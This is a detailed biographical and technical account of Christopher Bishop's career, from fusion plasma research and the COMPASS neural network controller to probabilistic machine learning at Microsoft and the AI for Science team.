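# Christopher Bishop: a career from theoretical physics and fusion research to Microsoft AI for Science

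## How did a theoretical physicist come to work on neural networks?

Christopher Bishop (born 1959) is a British physicist who became a machine learning researcher. He is a Technical Fellow at Microsoft, a senior rank for technical staff, and in 2022 he founded the company's AI for Science research team. He trained in theoretical physics, began his career in nuclear fusion research, and came to neural networks through his work with fusion data.

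### Oxford and Edinburgh

Bishop earned a first-class degree in physics at Oxford in 1980 and a doctorate in theoretical physics at Edinburgh in 1983, according to a career summary published with a 2011 interview in the British trade magazine The Engineer. His supervisors were David Wallace and Peter Higgs, after whom the Higgs boson is named. His thesis was titled *Semi-classical technique in field theory: some applications*.

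Quantum field theory treats particles as excitations of fields that fill space. Physicists usually calculate with it by starting from fields that do not interact and adding corrections in powers of a small number g, the strength of the interaction. This method misses some effects. For example, a field can tunnel out of a state that looks stable, at a rate containing a factor like e^(−A/g), where A is a positive constant. Adding more corrections does not reveal the tunnelling, because every term in the factor's power series in g is zero.

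In the semi-classical technique, one first solves the field's equations of motion as if there were no quantum mechanics, then writes the full field as this classical solution plus a small fluctuation, φ = φ_cl + η. One drops everything beyond η² in the action, the quantity from which the equations of motion follow. The classical solution gives the dominant factor in the answer, and the fluctuations give the first quantum correction through an integral that can be solved exactly. Dashen, Hasslacher and Neveu used such approximations in *Non-Perturbative Methods and Extended Hadron Models in Field Theory* to find the particles that a field theory contains. McKane used them in *Vacuum Instability in Scalar Field Theories*, a Southampton thesis from the same period, to calculate how a theory with no stable vacuum decays.

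### Plasma theory at Culham

Bishop went from Edinburgh to the Theoretical Physics Division of Culham Laboratory in Oxfordshire, according to Microsoft's biography of him, *Christopher Bishop*. He had already worked there in the summer as a student on the Joint European Torus (JET), a large European fusion experiment. Culham took over British fusion research from Harwell and Aldermaston in the early 1960s and became the host site for JET in 1977, according to CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service.

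Fusion, the process that powers the sun, releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. The fuel has to reach tens of millions of degrees, and at that temperature it is a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have split into charged particles. Magnetic fields can hold and shape a plasma because its particles are charged. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that confines plasma this way.

Bishop's early papers dealt with the plasma's outer edge. Many tokamaks have a magnetic boundary called the separatrix. Inside it the field lines go round the ring without leaving the plasma, and outside it they run into the wall. In cross-section the separatrix crosses itself at an X-point. In the 1984 paper *Ideal MHD Ballooning Stability in the Vicinity of a Separatrix*, Bishop, Kirby and colleagues studied whether the plasma near this boundary resists ballooning modes, which are bulges driven by the plasma's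 own pressure. They found that stability depended mainly on where the X-point lay around the cross-section. The sharp change in the twist of the field lines near the separatrix, called shear, brought no significant benefit, although it might have been expected to help.

His 1986 paper, *Stability of Localised MHD Modes in Divertor Tokamaks*, applied the same kind of analysis to the H-mode, a state of unusually good confinement in which the pressure rises steeply just inside the edge. Ballooning theory normally gives one stable range at low pressure gradients and another at high ones, with an unstable gap between them. In Bishop's model, the separatrix and an electric current at the edge can together close the gap, so the gradient can rise without triggering the instability. The problem remained open after he left the field. Webster (2011), in *Magnetohydrodynamic tokamak plasma edge stability*,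 wrote that a good theory of stability at a separatrix with X-points had emerged only in the previous decade.

His best-remembered proposal from Culham concerns a different ring-shaped machine, the reversed field pinch, which needs a thick metal shell around the plasma to stay stable. When the plasma bulges, it changes the magnetic flux through the shell, inducing eddy currents whose field pushes the plasma back. Because the metal has resistance, the flux gradually leaks through and the stabilising effect fades. This follows dψ/dt = −RI, where ψ is the disturbed flux at the shell, R is the shell's resistance and I is the eddy current. The team running Culham's own thin-shelled pinch reported in *RFP stability with a resistive shell in HBTX1C* (1989) that the current pulses lasted 3 to 5 milliseconds, against a shell time constant of 0.5 milliseconds, and that the instabilities theory predicted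 for a thin shell were prominent.

In *An Intelligent Shell for the Toroidal Pinch*, also from 1989, Bishop proposed replacing the thick shell with an active one. Sensors around the plasma detect the leaking flux, and amplifiers drive currents through coils to cancel it. The plasma then behaves as though a perfect conductor surrounded it, for much longer than any real metal would allow. In 1998 Okabayashi, Pomphrey and Hatcher credited the scheme to Bishop in *Circuit Equation Formulation of Resistive Wall Mode Feedback Stabilization Schemes*. They calculated that on a tokamak, with achievable amplifier gains, it would suppress one important instability for far longer than the shell's own time constant.

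Experimenters in Stockholm later built Bishop's intelligent shell. Drake, Bolzonella and colleagues used this feedback scheme on EXTRAP T2R, a pinch with a thin shell. According to Brunsell, Olofsson and colleagues, EXTRAP T2R was the first device to suppress several of these wall instabilities at once. *Advanced feedback control methods in EXTRAP T2R reversed field pinch* describes a later campaign that compared Bishop's scheme with two alternatives and stabilised every unstable wall mode for a whole discharge, about ten times the wall's time constant.

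The intelligent shell uses feedback control, which means measuring a system while it runs and immediately using the error to correct it. Like the neural network experiment that followed, it has magnetic sensors around the vessel, fast electronics and control coils, but it involves no learning.

### From rules to learning

Bishop told The Engineer that artificial intelligence had fascinated him since he was a boy, when he saw *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which a computer holds conversations and plays chess. By the time he was at university, the field had turned to expert systems, programs built from rules that human specialists supplied. These did not interest him. He thought they were brittle because "the world can't be described by simple rules." He wanted computers to learn from experience, and the links between neural networks and statistics attracted him. In the late 1980s, as neural networks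 became popular again, he began applying them to data from the fusion experiments at Culham.

This is Bishop's own account, given more than twenty years later, when his side of the argument had done well. The dates support it. In 1990 he became director of the Applied Neurocomputing Centre at AEA Technology, the commercial side of the UK Atomic Energy Authority.

According to Windsor, Haynes and colleagues (1994), in *On-line control of the COMPASS-D tokamak using a neural network*, the centre sold software and consultancy for problems such as pattern recognition, process control and data mining. AEA Technology had also led a European project called ANNIE, which compared neural networks with the best conventional methods on industrial tasks. On many of these tasks the networks were no more accurate, but they could be much faster. For example, one network classified weld defects from ultrasonic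 data about as well as a conventional program and was fast enough to do it during the inspection, which is the kind of speed needed to control a tokamak.

### The COMPASS experiment

*A Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Equilibrium Control* (Bishop, Cox and colleagues, 1992) set out a plan to use a neural network to control the plasma in COMPASS, a tokamak at Culham. The results were published in 1994 and 1995, after Bishop had left for a chair at Aston University. *Fast feedback control of a high temperature fusion plasma* (Bishop, Haynes and colleagues, 1994) described the work as the first use of neural networks to control the plasma in a tokamak. Others had already used networks to work out a plasma's shape from magnetic measurements, and the new step was to use the network's output to control the plasma in real time.

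*Real-Time Control of a Tokamak Plasma Using Neural Networks*, a conference paper by Bishop, Haynes and colleagues, gives the fullest description of the work. Early tokamaks held plasmas with a circular cross-section, which were fairly easy to control. COMPASS could produce ellipses, D-shapes and beans, which keep their energy in better. These shapes are harder to make because several coil currents must change together, and because the plasma usually starts out nearly round and has to change shape during the pulse. A stretched plasma also tends to drift up or down. Nearby metal slows this drift from a timescale of microseconds to milliseconds, as Okabayashi and colleagues explain, and feedback has to correct the drift that remains.

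The controller therefore needs to know the plasma's shape at every moment, and it cannot see the shape directly. It has the readings of small magnetic coils around the vessel. The physics that connects the two is the balance between the plasma's pressure and the magnetic force, which the Grad-Shafranov equation expresses:

Δ*ψ = −μ₀R² p′(ψ) − F F′(ψ)

Here ψ is the magnetic flux, R the distance from the machine's central axis, p the plasma pressure and F a measure of the field running round the ring. Δ* is a differential operator, μ₀ is a constant, and the primes mean rates of change with respect to ψ. The unknown ψ appears inside p and F as well as on the left, so the equation is non-linear and has no general formula for its solution. Finding a solution by iteration took several minutes per plasma on a fast workstation of the time, but the controller needed an answer within about 50 microseconds.

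Bishop and colleagues did the slow work in advance. They solved the equation for more than 2,000 different plasmas covering the positions and shapes that COMPASS could reach. To each one they fitted a simple curve:

R(θ) = R₀ + a cos(θ + δ sin θ)
Z(θ) = Z₀ + aκ sin θ

As the angle θ goes from 0 to 360 degrees, the point (R, Z) traces the plasma's boundary. R₀ and Z₀ locate the centre, a is half the width, δ makes the shape more or less triangular, and κ is the elongation, the ratio of height to width, which is 1 for a circle. Each computed plasma gave one training example, with the magnetic signals as input and the shape parameters as the correct output.

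A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, or weights, which a computer sets by fitting examples. The COMPASS network had one layer of hidden units, the intermediate elements between inputs and outputs. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs and passes it through the S-shaped function tanh, and each output is a weighted sum of the hidden units:

y_k = Σ_j w_kj tanh(Σ_i v_ji x_i + b_j) + c_k

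The tanh lets the network fit nonlinear relations. Without it, the network would reduce to a single linear map, which many tokamaks then used to get from signals to shape. Training adjusts the weights v and w and the offsets b and c to minimize the sum of squared errors over the examples.

Two decisions about the inputs mattered. First, the team chose 16 of COMPASS's 120 usable magnetic signals by sequential forward selection, which adds whichever signal helps most at each step. They measured the improvement with a linear map, so if anything the selection favoured the linear method that the network was competing against. Second, they divided all the signals by a quantity proportional to the plasma current before passing them to the network. Doubling every current in the machine doubles every magnetic field but leaves the plasma's shape unchanged, and the division meant the network didn't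 have to learn this rule from examples.

In software, the best network with vertical position, radial position and elongation as outputs had 16 hidden units and a normalised test error of 11.7, compared with 18.3 for the best possible linear map. The network's error was 36% lower, though Bishop and colleagues put the reduction at about 30%. They also used the test set to choose the number of hidden units, which makes the network's reported error slightly too low.

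No ordinary computer of the time was fast enough to run the network in the control loop, so the team built the network in electronic hardware. Signals passed through it in parallel as analogue voltages, while the weights were stored in digital memory and could be reloaded. The design required a bandwidth of at least 20 kHz and precision equivalent to 8 bits. A pair of transistors produced the tanh curve, but the curve shifted with temperature. The team solved this with a chip that held five transistors in close thermal contact. Two produced the curve, one heated the chip and two measured its temperature, and a small feedback circuit kept the temperature steady.

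This hardware had room for only 4 hidden units, so the network that controlled the plasma was weaker than the one behind the 11.7. It controlled only the elongation, which the operators programmed to follow a series of steps. The network's estimate of the elongation provided the feedback, while its two position outputs were recorded for later analysis. Compared with full Grad-Shafranov calculations made after the pulse, the network's elongation was typically off by about 0.07 on values up to about 1.5, or roughly 5%. Bishop and colleagues attributed part of this error to drift in the circuits that processed the coil signals and part to the shortage of hidden units. From their simulations, they expected larger networks to get within a few per cent.

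The pulse showed that a neural network could work inside the control loop. The network was compared with a linear method only in software, so the pulse did not show that it controlled the plasma better than a linear method would have.

Windsor and colleagues reported the next step in September 1994, on the same machine, by then called COMPASS-D. Bishop was not an author. The hardware now took 32 inputs and had 15 hidden units, the number that gave the lowest test error. Larger networks fitted the training examples better but did worse on new ones. This time the network controlled the height of the plasma's upper edge, replacing the existing linear estimate. When the operators programmed a 20 mm shift partway through a pulse, a television camera recorded the plasma moving. Windsor and colleagues reported a height error of about 3 mm.

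### Neural networks at Culham in 2026

Culham now operates MAST Upgrade, which Majid, in *Breakthrough in fusion*, describes as the world's largest spherical tokamak. In 2026 neural networks helped control its plasma, and Amorisco, Pentland and colleagues (2026) reported the experiments in *Real-time virtual circuits for plasma shape control via neural network emulators*. They write that recent neural network controllers at the American tokamak DIII-D and the Chinese tokamak EAST build on earlier experiments, citing the journal version of the COMPASS paper, Bishop, Haynes and colleagues (1995), and a 1997 paper by Windsor's group. Other groups have since gone further and used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, to command the coils directly.

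The MAST Upgrade team kept the conventional controller and changed one part of it. Every coil affects every aspect of the plasma's shape, so operators use virtual circuits, which are combinations of coil-current changes that each adjust one feature of the shape without changing the others. If S is the matrix of how much each feature responds to each coil, then a small current change δI alters the shape by δP ≈ S δI. The virtual circuits are the columns of the pseudoinverse of S, the closest equivalent of an inverse for a non-square matrix. But S changes with the plasma, and computing it from the Grad-Shafranov equation takes at least several seconds. Operators therefore prepare a few sets of virtual circuits beforehand and switch between them at fixed times, and these become inaccurate if the plasma departs from the plan.

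Ross, Holt and colleagues (2026), in a paper also titled *Real-time virtual circuits for plasma shape control via neural network emulators*, trained networks to supply S in real time. These networks, called emulators, learn from the results of a slow simulation and then give similar results much faster. The team computed 1,676,423 plasmas, compared with about 2,000 for COMPASS, and kept 918,124 after discarding cases where one feature's position was uncertain. Eight networks, most with 256 hidden units in each layer, predict seven features of the shape from 17 inputs, with average errors between about 0.3 and 2.4 mm.

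The new networks also run in the opposite direction to the COMPASS network, which calculated the plasma's shape from magnetic measurements and served as a sensor. They predict the shape from coil currents, and the team differentiates them to find out how the plasma would respond to a change. When Ross and colleagues requested 5 mm shifts in simulation, the errors were typically 1 to 5% for the main body of the plasma and about 15% for the strike point, where the exhaust meets the wall. The strike point is also difficult to isolate with virtual circuits computed from the full physics.

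On the real machine the networks refreshed the virtual circuits about every 5 milliseconds. Machine time did not allow a systematic comparison with the conventional method, so Amorisco and colleagues make no claim to have beaten it. They ran four pulses of increasing difficulty:

| Pulse | Features under neural network control | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 53996 | Three, held constant | Ran to its planned end, close to target |
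| 54000 | Four, with deliberate changes of shape | Followed the changes until a protection system ended the pulse at 563 ms, which the team did not attribute to the networks |
| 54002 | Six, with a large change towards a taller plasma | Completed the change, then lost control of the shape at about 380 ms |
| 54168 | All seven at once | Reached its planned ramp-down at 1 s, with rougher tracking |

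In the third pulse, the plasma touched a part of the wall called the nose. The earlier simulation had not predicted this contact. The team had not controlled the one feature that measures the distance between the plasma and the nose.

The fourth was a stress test under conditions that operators normally avoid. Around 0.5 seconds into the pulse, two of the seven features were responding to the coils in almost the same way. Moving one without the other then required very large currents, and small errors grew with them. Amorisco and colleagues think this may explain the rough tracking, but they have not established it. They propose damping the matrix inversion, which would leave the networks unchanged. They also want to give the networks live estimates of the current and pressure inside the plasma, because the estimates in these experiments came from earlier pulses.

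## What did he do at Aston University and Microsoft Research Cambridge?

Bishop moved to Aston University in Birmingham as professor of computer science in 1993, before the COMPASS results came out. In 1997 he joined Microsoft's new research laboratory in Cambridge. He led its machine learning research and, from 2015 to 2022, the whole laboratory.

### The Neural Computing Research Group

Aston University head-hunted Bishop for the Neural Computing Research Group it was starting, according to Scientific Computing World's *Teaching computers to think and play games*, a profile from about 2004. He set up and led the group. Aston University's *Impact of Machine-Learning based Visual Analytics* names several people who worked there in his time: David Lowe, who also became a professor in 1993, the lecturers Christopher Williams and Ian Nabney, the doctoral student Markus Svensén and the postdoctoral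 researcher Michael Tipping.

Much of their work was on plotting complicated data in two dimensions so that people could see its structure. Others in the group studied how well a trained model handles examples it has not seen. *Studies on the generalisation of Gaussian processes and Bayesian neural networks* (1998), a thesis that Williams supervised, included an experiment in which networks labelled regions of outdoor photographs. The group also ran a project on checking that neural network systems work as intended, recorded in the Neural Computing Research Group's *Validation and Verification of Neural Network Systems*.

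Other people used the group's methods through Netlab, a free software toolbox that Nabney described in a 2002 book. Users have downloaded the toolbox more than 48,000 times, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Ian Nabney*.

### Learning methods as statistical models

Bishop's work at Aston and most of his work at Microsoft share the idea that a learning method is a statistical model based on assumptions its user can write down. In *Neural Networks*, Jordan and Bishop (1996) described networks as graphs that "make probabilistic assumptions about data", and learning as a search for parameter values that are probable given the data.

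The COMPASS network shows what this means. Its training minimised the sum of squared errors, which looks like a neutral choice. But suppose that each correct output t_n is the network's output y(x_n, w) plus Gaussian noise, the familiar bell curve, with variance s². The probability of the data D then satisfies

−ln p(D | w) = (1/2s²) Σ_n (t_n − y(x_n, w))² + constant

The weights w with the smallest squared error therefore make the data most probable. Training this way in effect assumes that the noise is Gaussian and equally large everywhere. That assumption is poor if a few sensors sometimes give wild readings, and a better one leads to a different error function.

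The user can also assume, before any data arrive, that small weights are more likely than large ones. Bayes's rule then adds a penalty proportional to Σw² to the error. This discourages over-fitting, in which a network learns the noise in its training examples and does badly on new ones. A full Bayesian treatment averages the predictions from every plausible setting of the weights, so the answer comes with a measure of uncertainty. Bishop's introduction to these techniques, *Bayesian methods for neural networks* (1995), presented them as a potential solution to over-fitting. Researchers had only recently begun to apply them to networks.

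### Probabilistic principal component analysis

Bishop's best-known example of this approach added explicit assumptions to principal component analysis (PCA), which had none. PCA dates back to 1901 and simplifies data with many measurements per item. Suppose each item is a vector t of d numbers. The covariance matrix S describes how the measurements vary together. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions along which the data are uncorrelated, and each eigenvalue is the variance along the corresponding direction. PCA keeps the q directions with the largest eigenvalues and drops the rest. This geometrical procedure does not give a probability for a new item.

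Tipping and Bishop (1999), in *Probabilistic principal component analysis*, obtained the same directions from a model of how the data arise:

t = Wx + μ + ε

Here x is a vector of q hidden variables, drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in each dimension. The matrix W turns it into a pattern across the d measurements, μ is the average item, and ε is Gaussian noise with the same variance σ² in every measurement. It follows that t is also Gaussian, with mean μ and covariance

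C = WWᵀ + σ²I

where I is the identity matrix. Fitting the model means finding the W and σ² that make the observed data most probable, and there is an exact answer. The noise variance σ² is the average of the discarded eigenvalues. The columns of W are the retained eigenvectors, each multiplied by √(λ − σ²), where λ is its eigenvalue. (Any rotation of the hidden variables fits equally well.)

If four measurements have a covariance matrix with eigenvalues 5, 2, 0.6 and 0.4, and the model keeps two hidden dimensions, the noise variance is σ² = (0.6 + 0.4)/2 = 0.5. The model scales the two retained directions by √4.5 ≈ 2.12 and √1.5 ≈ 1.22. Adding the noise back gives variances of 4.5 + 0.5 = 5 and 1.5 + 0.5 = 2, which match the data exactly. In each of the two discarded directions, the model's variance is 0.5, while the data's variances are 0.6 and 0.4.

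The model can now be used to measure how unusual a new item is. An item 3 units from the average along the first direction is unremarkable, because its squared distance divided by the variance is 9/5 = 1.8. The same distance along a discarded direction gives 9/0.5 = 18, which is very unlikely under the model. Ordinary PCA provides no such measure. The model also treats part of every measurement as noise, so the best estimate of the first item's underlying position is 2.7 units from the average instead of 3. As σ² shrinks to zero, this correction disappears and the model reduces to ordinary PCA.

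Tipping and Bishop tried the method on 38 examples of tobamoviruses, a group of plant viruses, with 18 measurements each. They deleted values at random with a probability of 20%, which left every virus with at least one gap. The fitted model still produced a picture with the main features of the original. They then compared several Gaussian models by their estimated error on new data:

| Covariance model | Free parameters | Prediction error (lower is better) |
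|---|---|---|
| Same variance in every direction | 1 | 18.6 |
| Separate variance for each measurement | 18 | 19.6 |
| Probabilistic PCA, q = 1 | 19 | 16.8 |
| Probabilistic PCA, q = 2 | 36 | 14.8 |
| Probabilistic PCA, q = 3 | 52 | 15.6 |
| Unrestricted covariance | 171 | 3193.5 |

The unrestricted model has 171 numbers to estimate from 38 viruses and over-fits badly. By choosing q, the user can get a model between too rigid and too flexible. This is one small data set, chosen as an illustration, so it is weak evidence of how large the gain would be elsewhere.

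A probability model can also be part of a larger one. Tipping and Bishop pointed out in *Mixtures of Probabilistic Principal Component Analyzers* that ordinary PCA does not define a probability density, so there was no unique way to combine several PCAs, and earlier attempts had been partly ad hoc. Probabilistic PCA models can be combined by the standard rules for mixtures because they define densities, and each component can describe a different cluster of the data.

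Lawley in 1953 and Anderson and Rubin in 1956 had already found that scaled eigenvectors are stationary points of the likelihood, but Tipping and Bishop thought this work was not widely known. They added the proof that the principal eigenvectors give the highest likelihood.

Probabilistic PCA can only fit a flat surface through the data. Bishop, Svensén and Williams had already built a curved version, the Generative Topographic Mapping, at Aston in 1996. It lays a grid of points on a flat sheet, bends the sheet through the space of the data with an adjustable function, and centres a Gaussian distribution on each grid point. Fitting these distributions to the data determines the sheet's shape, and flattening the sheet gives a two-dimensional map of the data.

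### The move to Microsoft

Tipping and Bishop submitted their PCA paper in April 1997, and by the time it appeared both worked for Microsoft. Bishop had taken a sabbatical from Aston to run a six-month programme at the Isaac Newton Institute in Cambridge. In their report as organisers, *Neural Networks and Machine Learning*, Bishop, Haussler and colleagues called it the largest international event of its kind in the field. They counted among its most notable successes the new collaboration between neural network researchers and specialists in graphical models, two communities that had never worked together so closely for so long. Graphical models are diagrams that show which variables in a probability model depend directly on which others.

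Bishop recalled in Microsoft's *60 seconds with … Cambridge Research Lab Director Chris Bishop* that the programme opened on 1 July 1997, the day Microsoft announced its Cambridge laboratory, its first outside the United States. Roger Needham, who had run the university's Computer Laboratory for many years, was setting up the new laboratory. Some academics disliked the venture, and Needham needed to establish its scientific standing quickly. He offered Bishop one of the top jobs. Bishop later joked to The Engineer that the whole of Microsoft Research, "all three of them", had arrived by taxi to see him.

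Bishop had been expecting to take a chair in artificial intelligence at Edinburgh. According to Scientific Computing World, when he rang the university's principal to withdraw, the principal suggested that he do both that job and the one at Microsoft. Bishop became a part-time professor at Edinburgh and travelled there about once a month for a few days. At Microsoft he didn't have to apply for grants, and he kept publishing as he would have at a university.

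His doctoral student Neil Lawrence, who had joined the Aston group in October 1996, also transferred to Cambridge, in January 1998 (Lawrence, 1999, *Neil Lawrence*). In *David MacKay Symposium* (2016), Lawrence recalled that there was very little machine learning in Cambridge at the time outside Microsoft Research and the physicist David MacKay's group. He is now the DeepMind Professor of Machine Learning at the University of Cambridge.

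### Machine Learning and Perception

Bishop became an assistant director of the laboratory and headed its Machine Learning and Perception group. One of his main subjects was variational inference. In most interesting models nobody can calculate exactly how probable each setting of the hidden variables is, given the data. Variational inference replaces that exact distribution p with a simpler one, q, and adjusts q to bring it close. The method relies on an identity:

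ln p(D) = L(q) + KL(q‖p)

KL measures how far q is from p and is never negative. The left side does not depend on q, so raising L, which is computable, reduces KL. The simplest choice of q treats all the hidden variables as independent. During the Newton Institute programme, Bishop, Lawrence and Brendan Frey showed that a richer q, in which the variables form a chain, is also practical.

Bishop and his colleague John Winn then wrote a program that automated the procedure. The user drew a graphical model with a mouse, and the program generated the software to do the inference. They put it on the web for other researchers to try.

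The group also trained the computer-controlled cars in Forza, an Xbox racing game, on data from a human driver. Earlier games had used rules with some randomness added. Nobody at Microsoft had asked for this work. The researchers liked computer games, and they had to travel to the company's headquarters in Redmond to persuade the product team that it was worth the risk.

TrueSkill, which matches players of similar ability on the Xbox Live gaming service, reached many more people. Ralf Herbrich, Tom Minka and Thore Graepel designed it at the Cambridge laboratory. Bishop promoted it as the work of his group but was not one of its authors. TrueSkill represents each player's skill as a bell curve, whose mean is the best estimate of that skill and whose standard deviation measures the uncertainty. It assumes that a player's performance in a game is their skill plus random noise, and that the player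 who performs better wins. After each result, it updates the curves using Bayes's rule.

In its standard form, TrueSkill gives a newcomer a skill estimate with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 8.3. If one newcomer beats another in a game that can't end in a draw, the winner's mean rises to about 29, the loser's falls to about 21, and both standard deviations drop to about 7.2. Later corrections get smaller as the uncertainty shrinks. Bishop told The Engineer that TrueSkill could estimate a player's ability accurately after 5 games, compared with 50 under the previous system.

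Minka, Winn, John Guiver and other colleagues built Infer.NET, a probabilistic programming system that extends the same approach to models in general. The user writes a short program that describes how the data might have arisen, and the software carries out the inference. According to Bishop, TrueSkill would take about a dozen lines.

### Laboratory director

As director from 2015, Bishop decided which research to fund. He told Microsoft this was the hardest part of the job, because he had to weigh long-term projects that might prove revolutionary against others already close to use. He also coordinated Microsoft's wider presence in Cambridge. The laboratory's work covered cloud infrastructure, security, workplace productivity, computational biology and healthcare, according to his speaker biography for the Applied Machine Learning Days conference.

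His favourite product from the laboratory was Clutter, which separated urgent email from the rest and had tens of millions of users. It used a hierarchical Bayesian model, which learns what people have in common and treats each person as a variation on it. Clutter could therefore start with sensible average behaviour for a new user and adapt to that person as evidence accumulated.

Bishop made healthcare one of the laboratory's priorities. He hoped that machine learning would help doctors predict and prevent illness. His former doctoral student Danielle Belgrave worked in the healthcare group and used probabilistic models to find subtypes of disease that develop differently over time. She had held a Microsoft PhD scholarship, according to Khipu's *Danielle Belgrave*, and took her doctorate at Manchester. She later became a vice-president for AI at the drug company GSK, according to the Five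 Islands AI Conference.

### Three textbooks

Many people in the field know Bishop mainly through his textbooks. *Neural Networks for Pattern Recognition* (1995) starts with probability and density estimation, then covers networks and ends with Bayesian methods. Neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told Scientific Computing World that the book made Bishop's name and was the first to explain how networks rest on statistics. It stayed in use for a long time. On *Introduction to Neural Computation (Level 4/M)*, a university course page with exam papers up to 2015, Bullinaria called it "the book I always use", though it did not cover the whole course.

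Neural networks take up one of the fourteen chapters in *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning* (2006). The others cover the wider family of probabilistic methods, including graphical models, variational inference, probabilistic PCA and kernel methods (which make predictions by comparing new examples with old ones).

Bishop began updating that book during the 2020 lockdown with his son Hugh, who later joined the self-driving company Wayve. They soon decided that the subject needed a new book. *Deep Learning: Foundations and Concepts* came out at the end of 2023, with a free online version. It still opens with probability, but most of it covers deep networks, including transformers, the design behind large language models, and diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Bishop said in Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* (2023) that the aim was to pick out the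 20 or so ideas a newcomer needs to read current papers.

According to Microsoft, *Deep Learning* was Springer Nature's best-selling book of both 2024 and 2025. The company gives no sales figures.

### Probabilistic programming and large neural networks

In 2011 Bishop told The Engineer that Infer.NET was "our big thing for the next five to 10 years". Researchers had been writing new software for every application, and he wanted a general platform that everyone could use. One of his goals before retiring was to help make probabilistic programming a lasting success. He also predicted that the coming decade would be a golden age for machine learning, because computers had become fast and cheap and data sets had grown from thousands of examples to millions or billions.

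The golden age arrived, but large neural networks drove it, while probabilistic programming remained a specialist tool. In 2012 a deep network won the main image recognition contest by a wide margin, and neural networks then became the dominant method in speech, translation and language. A general platform did appear, as software that differentiates any network automatically, so researchers no longer have to work out each training procedure by hand. Bishop called this revolutionary in 2023.

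Bishop told Microsoft Research that machine learning had gone through three eras: neural networks, then a period when they fell out of favour and many other methods flourished, then deep networks. In the first era, researchers had to build a great deal of expert knowledge into the inputs, and a small network handled the final step. As networks and data sets grew, researchers could remove some of that knowledge and rely more on the data.

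Bishop thought assumptions were still necessary. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that nobody can learn from data without assuming something, and gave the transformer's attention mechanism as an example of an assumption built into a network's structure. He also described language models in the terms he had used since Aston, saying that a model learns the probability distribution the text came from by learning to predict the next word. A person can read less of these models than of those from the 1990s. In probabilistic PCA every assumption fits on one line, whereas a language model's knowledge is spread over as many as a trillion learned numbers. Bishop said researchers now probe these by experiment, rather as neurobiologists study a brain.

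## What is Microsoft's AI for Science, and what was his part in it?

AI for Science is a Microsoft Research team that applies machine learning to the natural sciences, mainly to molecules and materials. Bishop founded it in 2022, when he stepped down as director of the Cambridge laboratory, and directed it until at least 2025. The job took him back to a problem he had met at Culham, where physicists knew the equations but could not solve them fast enough for the results to be useful.

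### Founding the team

Bishop recalled in a podcast interview, Bishop and Strickland's *NeurIPS 2024* (2024), that around 2021 he came to think deep learning was especially relevant to scientific discovery. He pitched a new team to Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, who liked the idea. Bishop announced the team, called AI4Science, in his July 2022 post *AI4Science to empower the fifth paradigm of scientific discovery*.

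The team started with dozens of people in the UK, China and the Netherlands, including machine learning researchers, quantum physicists, chemists, molecular biologists and software engineers. Tie-Yan Liu's group in China had already built Graphormer, software for training models of molecules, which had won a competition to predict how molecules behave on a catalyst. A Cambridge group was already working with the drug company Novartis on designing new medicines. In Bishop and Frank Noé's *AI4Science in Conversation*, Bishop later announced a laboratory in Berlin and the arrival of Noé, who combines AI with theoretical chemistry. By December 2025 Microsoft Research listed the team's locations as the UK, the Netherlands and Germany, but not China.

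Bishop gave two reasons for concentrating on molecules. The first was that Microsoft wanted work that could have a very large effect, and almost everything people use is made of atoms. The second was the number of possible molecules. He put the number of small molecules that might serve as drugs at about 10^60, so nobody could ever make and test more than a tiny fraction of them.

### Five paradigms of science

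Bishop explained the team's purpose with a scheme from Jim Gray, a computer scientist at Microsoft who had won the Turing Award. Gray divided the history of science into four paradigms, and Bishop added a fifth:

| Paradigm | Method | Example |
|---|---|---|
| First | Observe regularities in nature | A large rock and a small one, dropped together, land together |
| Second | Describe nature with equations | Newton's laws of motion, Maxwell's equations |
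| Third | Solve the equations on a computer | Numerical weather forecasts |
| Fourth | Analyse large amounts of measured data | Particle collisions at CERN |
| Fifth (Bishop's) | Train neural networks on computer solutions of the equations | The COMPASS plasma controller |

The newer paradigms do not replace the older ones. Bishop told Strickland that the first paradigm is still the most important, because experiments determine what is true.

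Scientists use machine learning in both the fourth and fifth paradigms, but the data come from instruments in the fourth and from simulations in the fifth. Every simulated example comes with an answer, though the answer is only as accurate as the simulation, and researchers who need more examples can generate them with more computing.

Bishop does not present the idea as new and gives the COMPASS network as an early example. He argues that the fifth paradigm deserves its own name because the same speed-up, usually a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, keeps appearing in unrelated fields and changes what scientists can attempt. One could also call it a faster version of the third paradigm, since scientists use an emulator to answer the same questions as the simulation it was trained on.

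### How an emulator works

Suppose a chemist wants to know some property of a great many molecules. The chemist first chooses a varied sample and solves the equations numerically for each molecule, which is slow, then trains a neural network on the solutions, as Bishop's team did for COMPASS. The network can then estimate the property for a molecule outside the sample without solving the equations.

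All the expense comes before the first answer, so an emulator is worth building only for a question that people will ask many times. Some invented round numbers show how this works. If one simulation takes an hour and training needs 10,000 of them, the data cost 10,000 hours of computing. Let training take another 1,000 hours and each answer one second. For N questions, the costs in hours are

simulation: N
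emulator: 11,000 + N/3,600

The two total times are equal at N ≈ 11,003, so the emulator saves time only after just over 11,000 queries. With 5,000 queries, it would have taken longer than doing without it. A million queries take about 11,300 hours with the emulator instead of a million hours, so the whole job is 89 times faster, even though each individual answer arrives 3,600 times faster.

In his 2024 keynote *The Revolution in Scientific Discovery*, Bishop described how Microsoft's Azure Quantum group, which worked closely with his team, searched for a battery electrolyte that needed less lithium. The group started with more than 32 million candidate materials. Part of the screening relied on density functional theory (DFT), a standard way to compute the energy of molecules and materials, and an emulator trained on DFT results was more than 1,000 times faster. The search took 80 hours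 of computing instead of many years. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory then made the best candidate, and test batteries containing it used 70% less lithium than standard ones.

### Reliability outside the training data

An emulator's main weakness is that it can be wrong about cases unlike those it learned from. Bishop acknowledged this in *Supercomputer Emulator*, an August 2022 interview in IEEE Spectrum. He added that emulators are not usually more accurate than their training data, so they also inherit the simulation's errors.

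He has suggested several remedies, including active learning, which he mentioned in the same interview when asked how much data an emulator needs. In active learning, the system selects more simulations to run where its predictions are most uncertain. This works if the network's uncertainty estimates are reliable, but networks sometimes assign high confidence to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs.

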